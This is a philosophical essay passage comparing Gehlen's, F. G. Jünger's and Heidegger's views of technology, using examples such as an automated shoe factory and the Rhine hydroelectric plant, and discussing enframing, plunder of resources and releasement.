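Gehlen and Jünger disagree about repetition. Gehlen thinks that regular return is the greatest stability a changing world can offer, and that people feel it in their own pulse. Jünger associates mechanical repetition with death. He could point out that a pulse, unlike a clock, speeds up when a person climbs stairs. But a thermostat also responds to changes around it. Jünger compares the automaton to a gramophone record that always produces the same piece. His comparison fits an assembly line better than a device that corrects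 itself. Gehlen, who wrote after the arrival of cybernetics, understood automatic machinery better.

Jünger is more perceptive about the people who work with machines. The parts of a machine are interchangeable, and he saw that the work people do on it becomes interchangeable too. Managers can divide the work into separate functions and assign anyone to any of them. It loses the bodily coherence it had as a handicraft. The worker becomes more mobile, which makes him easier to deploy against his will. Jünger thought Marx had understood the worker's economic dependence on the employer but overlooked his dependence on the factory's machinery.

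Jünger compares the machine to a rigid prosthesis that influences the movements of the person attached to it. This is close to Gehlen's idea of organ replacement, except that Gehlen considers what the device does for its wearer, while Jünger considers how the wearer has to move because of it. Jünger extends the point to households, where anyone who has gas, electricity or a telephone installed gets something useful but also joins a network that others administer from a centre.

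### An automated factory that halves working hours

Neither Gehlen nor Jünger discusses the following case, so we have to infer what they would say about it from their views. A shoe factory installs automatic machinery. It makes as many shoes as before, and everyone's working week falls from forty hours to twenty at the same pay.

Gehlen would count twenty hours of relief for each worker. He quotes R. Wagner, a writer on biological regulation, who says that habit frees the cerebral cortex from everyday and trivial matters and keeps it available for rarer demands. Automatic machinery could do the same on a larger scale, by freeing the workers' attention from stitching soles for something more interesting.

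Jünger would ask who built the machinery and what it consumes. If people elsewhere have to work longer to make and repair it, we should subtract their hours from the saving. Suppose this comes to five hours a week per factory worker. The net saving is then fifteen hours, which is still a lot. Working hours per person in the industrial countries have fallen a long way since the nineteenth century, so the extra work has not cancelled out the saving. Jünger may still be right that the total amount of work has grown, because many more people are working, but that doesn't mean the shoemakers have gained nothing.

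He would also ask what the freed time is like. He claimed that industry allows exhausted workers only as much free time as they need to keep working. This can't be true of the shoe factory, since nobody needs twenty extra hours to recover from a twenty-hour week. His remaining complaint is that people will waste the time. Some will, but a worker who spends the afternoon watching football with his children could reasonably object to someone calling that time dead.

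The objection about plunder is more serious, and it doesn't depend on the objection about leisure. If the factory ran on sunlight and reused its materials, the plunder objection would lose most of its force, but the leisure objection would be unaffected. And a workshop of contented craftsmen would still be plundering if they cut down a forest for fuel without replanting it.

Both men also overlook the owner's decisions. With the same machinery, the owner could keep the forty-hour week and dismiss half the workers. The machinery would save just as much labour, and Gehlen could still call it relief. Jünger would blame the apparatus, although the owner would have made the decision. Who benefits from an automaton depends on contracts, ownership and labour law as well as on the machine.

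### Building culture in, or keeping watch

Gehlen discusses law on page 117 of his book, where he writes that culture cannot survive beside the apparatus and that people can rescue it only by bringing it into the apparatus. His example is justice. People who pursue their own advantage methodically and over a long time need others to trust them, so they have to concede some justice even if they care nothing for it. Once justice is part of an institution, it remains possible even when officials apply the rules out of mindless habit. In the shoe factory, this would mean putting the shorter week into a contract instead of relying on the owner's goodwill. Gehlen admits that such ideals can seem anaemic and ineffective, and says we should take this impression seriously.

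Jünger asks for watchfulness that is "comprehensive and penetrating", as quoted in the review in The European Conservative. He thinks anyone who wants to go on feeling that he is more than a cog in a gigantic machine must practise it. The reviewer takes this as an inward form of resistance and asks whether it is sufficient. Marchioni finds no way out in the book. Jünger rules out the most obvious one by arguing that workers who unite against the machine become organised, as technology requires everyone to be.

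Jünger does describe how people should live from the earth. Yamamoto quotes a passage in which the farmer may profit from the plants and animals he has raised, but always owes a sacrifice to Demeter, the goddess of the harvest. Without the goddess, this becomes a usable rule that people should restore what they take. But watchful critics are not enough to make a mining company follow it. Someone has to measure the damage, pass laws and send inspectors, and Jünger distrusted this kind of organisation. Gehlen's advice is more practical, although he does not say what limits people should build into the apparatus.

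### Jünger as a forerunner of ecology

Jünger's first critics treated the book as a product of its time. The writer Stephan Hermlin called it tragic in 1947 and expected later readers to see it as a magnificently bleak product of a decaying epoch. Karl Jaspers thought that Jünger had mistaken a reaction to the war for an insight into technology. Jünger finished the first draft in the summer of 1939, which counts against reading the book simply as a reaction to the Second World War. But he had fought in Flanders in the First World War, and he recalled that the man-made transformation of whole landscapes had shocked him more than the sight of the dead. So Jaspers may have been right about the source of the book's mood, but that does not refute Jünger's claims about coal or fertiliser.

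Later scholars have judged the book more favourably. According to Yamamoto, the sociologist Stefan Breuer considers it astonishingly wide in its vision and says it anticipated the modern debate on ecology. Jünger's biographer Andreas Geyer describes it as a secret bible for some activists concerned with ecology and globalisation. Marchioni finds in it several central themes of the political ecology of the 1970s, and Citkowska-Kimla regards Jünger as a precursor of the anti-globalisation movement. Crew's *Der Sinn der Erde beginnt sich zu ändern* places him with Klages, Spengler, Heidegger and Ernst Jünger in an early German discourse on the environment that scholars have overlooked.

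Calling him a "forerunner" is fair if it means that he saw the problem early. He wrote about exhausted soil, poisoned water and dying species when few people thought of them as parts of one problem. But he gave no measurements and no way of telling a tolerable rate of extraction from a ruinous one. He also worried mainly that the stocks would run out. The greater danger from coal has turned out to be the carbon dioxide from burning it, which would do harm even if the supply were endless.

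## Heidegger's enframing and his challenge to the anthropological view

Jünger feared that people would use up the earth's coal, while Heidegger asked how coal came to count as a stock at all. He did not think that human needs could explain this. He develops his reasons step by step in *The Question Concerning Technology*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1953, and warns his listeners not to fix on isolated sentences.

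Heidegger begins with two statements that everyone accepts, that technology is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. Together he calls them the instrumental and anthropological definition of technology. Even a jet aircraft is a means that people made for a purpose, so he finds the definition "uncannily correct". But he thinks a correct statement can miss the essence of a thing. What makes every tree a tree is not itself a tree, and he says the essence of technology is likewise nothing technological. According to Wilsch (2012), in *Technik und Ereignis im Denken Martin Heideggers*, Heidegger's complaint is that people who are asked what technology is list devices, purposes and needs without asking how such different things belong together.

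Means and ends are both causes, so Heidegger turns to the doctrine of the four causes. A silver chalice owes its existence to the silver, its shape, the sacrificial rite it is meant for and the silversmith. Heidegger claims that Aristotle had no idea of the smith as the real cause, the one who produces the effect, though we tend to think of him that way. This claim is contestable, since Aristotle lists the source of a change among his causes. On Heidegger's reading, the smith considers the other three causes and gathers them, so that the chalice lies ready for use. The Greeks called this bringing-forth *poiesis*, and Heidegger also applies the term to a blossom that opens by itself. To bring something forth is to bring it out of concealment, so making is a way of revealing.

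Wilsch admits that it is hard at first not to suspect Heidegger of merely exchanging one word for another. He defends Heidegger by saying that he wants to account for the way the chalice lies before us as well as for its existence. For example, the same piece of silver can be a holy vessel to a priest, an exhibit to a curator and so many grams of bullion to a thief. Heidegger's "revealing" concerns differences of this kind, but between whole ages rather than individuals.

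### The river on call

Heidegger argues that modern technology is also a way of revealing, but one that challenges nature to supply energy that people can extract and store. This is his reply to an objection he raises himself, that his account may fit Greek craftsmen but not machines built with the help of modern physics. The sails of an old windmill turn when the wind blows, but the miller doesn't store the wind's energy. A mining company, by contrast, treats a tract of land as a coal district and stockpiles the coal, so that the sun's warmth in it is available on demand to make steam and drive a factory. Farming has changed in the same way. Peasants used to entrust the seed to the soil and watch over its growth, whereas agriculture is now "the mechanized food industry".

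Heidegger's main example is the hydroelectric plant in the Rhine. The old wooden bridge joined the two banks for hundreds of years and left the river as it was. The power plant reverses this relation, because the Rhine is now a supplier of water power, as the plant requires. Heidegger grants that it may still be a river in a landscape, but only as something for tour groups to inspect when the vacation industry sends them there.

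Heidegger calls whatever stands ready for use standing-reserve (*Bestand*). An airliner on the runway is standing-reserve, even though it looks like an object in its own right, because it stands there only to guarantee that transport is possible, and every part of it has to be ready for takeoff. Enframing (*Gestell*, in everyday German a rack or a frame) is his term for the demand that everything show itself as standing-reserve. Nobody in particular makes this demand. Rods, pistons and engineers all have a place within enframing, but none of them is an example of it.

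The criterion of storage fits the examples badly. Most power plants on the Rhine store very little water and feed their electricity into the grid immediately, while many old watermills had a pond so that the miller could grind when he chose. The power plant differs from the mill because it belongs to a network, in which engineers can count on the river's output and replace it with that of a coal plant. Heidegger can base the distinction on this instead, since he also lists distributing and switching among the ways of challenging.

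The silver in Heidegger's chalice example is more awkward for his account. Much of the silver in classical Athens came from the mines at Laurion, where slaves dug the ore, and the men who leased those mines surely regarded the hill as a mineral deposit. Heidegger could reply that the Greeks did not approach everything this way. But that would mean the challenging of nature began in antiquity and only became widespread in the modern age, which makes the break between the ages less clean than his lecture suggests.

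### Destining, the danger and the saving power

People do the mining and the damming, but Heidegger denies that they control how things show themselves to begin with. A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather, yet he works for the lumber industry, whether he knows it or not. The industry needs cellulose to meet the demand for paper from newspapers and magazines, which supply their readers with opinions.

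A destining (*Geschick*) starts people on such a way of revealing. Heidegger insists that it is "never a fate that compels", and distinguishes someone who listens (*Hörender*) from someone in bondage (*Höriger*). Those who see enframing as one way of revealing among others no longer have to push technology on blindly or curse it as the work of the devil. Heidegger considers both attitudes equally unfree. William Lovitt, in his introduction to Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays* (1977), argues that Heidegger is not a determinist, because a person can respond to a destining and this response is real freedom. Wilsch calls the human role "medial", neither purely active nor purely passive.

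Heidegger limits this freedom. He says that human activity can never directly counter the danger, although human reflection can ponder it. A parliament that replaces a power plant with a solar park, for example, still treats nature as a supply of energy.

Heidegger uses "danger" mainly for what enframing does to people and to revealing, rather than for lethal machines. People who only order things as stock come to count as stock themselves, and he cites talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. They never quite become stock, because they take part in the ordering. At the same time, they pose as lords of the earth and imagine that they meet only themselves wherever they look. He considers it worse that ordering drives out every other way of revealing, until people no longer notice that ordering is itself a way of revealing.

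Heidegger then quotes two lines of the poet Friedrich Hölderlin, who wrote that where danger is, the saving power also grows. He seems to mean that anyone who recognises enframing for what it is also recognises that things need human beings in order to show themselves, and that this role is a dignity no one could have manufactured. As support he offers Goethe's blending of *währen*, "to last", with *gewähren*, "to grant", but this is weak evidence for a claim about anything other than the German language. Finally he turns to art, which the Greeks also called *techne*. He thinks art is related to technology but different enough from it to let people see the world differently, though he adds that no one can tell whether it will.

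For Heidegger, much as in the Christian doctrine of grace, people cannot rescue themselves by their own achievements and must be open to something granted. His lecture ends by calling questioning "the piety of thought", and Lovitt's introduction lists scholastic theology among the traditions that formed him. The likeness doesn't refute him, and he rejects any attempt to complete the everyday definition of technology with a religious explanation. But a Christian who hopes for grace believes in someone who gives it, whereas Heidegger's granting has no giver, so his hope rests largely on Hölderlin's poetry.

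### What need leaves unexplained

Heidegger could accept every item on Gehlen's list of human deficiencies. People's lack of fur explains why they need warmth and light fires, but not why a forest should appear to them as a quantity of cellulose. Weak organs are far older than industry, so they can't explain why the Rhine's place in people's lives has changed since the days of the wooden bridge. The forester's case also suggests that needs are not a fixed starting point, since nobody is born needing illustrated magazines.

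This is a strong argument against anyone who derives modern technology from need alone, but it is less clear that Gehlen does so. Wilsch reports that the Heidegger scholar Günther Seubold found the "current conception" of technology in Jaspers, who is an easier target. Gehlen calls even the striving for power a correct but insufficient explanation, which is nearly what Heidegger says of the instrumental definition. Gehlen also traces industry to historical causes, including analytical science. Heidegger would ask what made people think of putting exact science to use. That is a good question, but historians can also work on it by studying wages, fuel prices and patents.

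Heidegger looks beyond human motives to explain technology, while Gehlen adds another motive, the wish to find one's own likeness in the outer world. Gehlen calls the world of technology the "great man", as ingenious and as destructive as its maker. Heidegger would see this as a clear example of the illusion that people everywhere meet only themselves. His warning has some force, since a person who looks for his likeness in a machine such as a thermostat will find only the part of himself that resembles it.

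Heidegger also objects to starting from animals. In his *Letter on Humanism* (1947) he wrote that the human body is essentially different from an animal organism. Yet both he and Gehlen separate humans sharply from animals. Gehlen does so because he thinks only humans have to make a world fit to live in, and Heidegger because he reserves revealing for humans. Gehlen's version at least has the advantage that zoologists can correct it, as they did when they observed apes making tools.

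### What destining leaves unexplained

A defender of Gehlen can reply that destining names the change without explaining it. Heidegger gives no reason in the lecture why people began to treat nature as stock when they did, or why they did so in Europe. He says that revealing allots itself "suddenly and inexplicably to all thinking", because he thinks causal explanation belongs to particular ways of revealing and so cannot account for all of them. A reader can accept this and still expect evidence for his claims about peasants and Greeks.

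Heidegger tends to shield his claims from contrary evidence in advance. He concedes that mathematical physics arose in the seventeenth century, and powered machinery only in the second half of the eighteenth, which seems to count against the view that technology already governed physics. He answers that physics was the "herald" of enframing, and that what comes first in essence shows itself last. No date could count against that claim. In *The Turning*, the last of the Bremen lectures, he says that the danger stays disguised, and that this is why technology keeps looking like a means in human hands. Successful regulation of technology would then be part of the disguise.

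In his lecture, Heidegger sometimes claims that everything now shows itself as standing-reserve, and sometimes only that ordering threatens to crowd out other ways of seeing. In 2017 the New Zealand parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, in line with how the local Māori regard it. This counts against the first claim but not the second, which is more believable. The second can also be investigated by finding out how engineers, anglers and tour operators treat a river and whose view prevails when they disagree. It describes something real that Gehlen's theory of need misses. But one can accept this claim without accepting Heidegger's idea of destining, and explain the change it describes by the causes Gehlen lists.

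### Three verdicts on a power plant

On page 10 of his book, Gehlen treats hydroelectric power as independent of organic matter. A miller with an ox had to grow fodder, whereas a turbine operator needs rain but doesn't depend on anything growing. Gehlen sees this as releasing people from a limit, while Heidegger sees the river reduced to a supplier, but these descriptions of the same event don't contradict each other.

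Applying Jünger's idea of plunder to the Rhine plant gives a third result, though this is an application of his idea rather than a report of his own verdict. The plant does far better than a coal mine because rain refills the river, so the water is not used up. But it can still deplete the river's fish and gravel. Salmon had disappeared from the Rhine by the 1950s, partly because dams blocked their way, and dams also hold back gravel that the current would otherwise carry downstream. Barges now tip replacement gravel into the river below the dam at Iffezheim. By replacing gravel and providing working fish ladders, the operators would go a long way towards satisfying Jünger's rule that people should restore what they take.

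Replenishing a river's gravel would not satisfy Heidegger. He calls regulating and securing the chief characteristics of modern technology, and a river that engineers maintain this way is about as regulated and secured as a river can be. He objects to treating the river as a stock even if the stock never runs out, and this separates him from Jünger more clearly than anything else in the lecture. It also means that he gives no help to someone choosing between a dam and a coal plant. That person needs to ask what gets used up, as Jünger does, and what people gain, as Gehlen does.

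### What Heidegger may owe to Jünger

Heidegger's account nevertheless closely resembles Jünger's. Yamamoto compares Heidegger's remark about the food industry with Jünger's contrast between tractors on single-crop fields and the farmer who cares for what he grows, and finds almost no difference between them. He also thinks Jünger anticipated Heidegger's "human resources" by describing workers as replaceable parts and soldiers in a war of matériel as having become workers too.

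The most striking parallel is the word *Bestand*. Yamamoto points out that Jünger uses it in a passage on total war, where he says that evenly matched enemies who mobilise every means must exhaust all their stocks. But Yamamoto quotes the late edition, so it is unclear whether the word was in the 1946 text, let alone the version Heidegger read in 1942. If Jünger added it later, any influence could have run from Heidegger to Jünger.

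Even an early date would be weak evidence that Heidegger took the word from Jünger, because *Bestand* is an ordinary German word for inventory. Jünger seems to use it in that sense, for supplies that run out, while Heidegger says he means something more than "mere 'stock'". A blurb for Jünger's book, reproduced on the online archive Monoskop (dusan, 2016, *Friedrich Georg Jünger*), calls it a major source for Heidegger's turn to technology but gives no evidence. The parallels about farming and people are better grounds for suspecting that Heidegger drew on Friedrich Georg Jünger, though both men could have found the one about people in Ernst Jünger.

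In the 1949 Bremen version of his farming example, Heidegger said that motorised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers and extermination camps. This claim has no parallel in the passages Yamamoto compares, and Heidegger dropped it from the Munich lecture. It is appalling, and it also exposes a weakness of his method. If the essence of technology is the same in a combine harvester and a gas chamber, then we learn nothing from that essence about the most important difference between them.

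### Where Gehlen comes close to Heidegger

Gehlen and Heidegger differ less on science. Gehlen calls it outdated to think of technology as applied natural science, because industry, technology and science now presuppose one another. A physicist's problem partly defines the apparatus needed to solve it, and researchers "break open" nature by technical means, a phrase that would fit in Heidegger's lecture. Heidegger also notes that physics depends on apparatus, and he calls the idea that technology is applied science an illusion. Jünger agrees that technology drives research, and according to Marchioni he traces the modern attitude back to Descartes, who hoped that science would make people "masters and possessors of nature".

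On page 30, Gehlen describes an experimental attitude that spreads "with the irresistibility of a fate". People with this attitude vary one thing and keep the rest constant to see what happens. It began in science and technology, but he also finds it in Picasso's endless variations and in architects who invert the rules of building. Just before this, he describes a process that pushes human consciousness along in front of it while that consciousness believes itself sovereign. Thies is right that Gehlen had no taste for speculation about a history of being, Heidegger's succession of ages that each disclose the world differently. But Thies also notes that Gehlen saw technical models of thought taking over in the economy, politics, education and art.

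Gehlen attributes the spread to the enormous success of science and technology, which gave their way of thinking authority elsewhere. Art historians can check whether painters began working in series when he says they did. But Gehlen sounds more fatalistic than Heidegger in this passage, because his word for fate, *Verhängnis*, suggests the kind of unalterable course that Heidegger took pains to deny.

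### Releasement and asceticism

In a 1955 address in Messkirch, his home town, Heidegger recommended living with machines in a spirit of *Gelassenheit*, usually translated "releasement", by which he meant saying yes and no to technical devices at once. He thought people should use them, since attacking them blindly would be foolish, but should be able to let go of them at any time and not let them determine what matters. Gehlen put his hopes in asceticism, which is more demanding because an ascetic gives up the television that a released person may own while remaining inwardly free of it.

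Asceticism has the advantage of being visible to others, and if enough people practise it, factories will use less coal. Releasement could leave consumption unchanged, but it suits cases in which giving things up is impossible. Residents of a modern city cannot give up the electricity grid, but they can stop thinking of the Rhine only as a source of electricity, and may then object to proposals for another dam.
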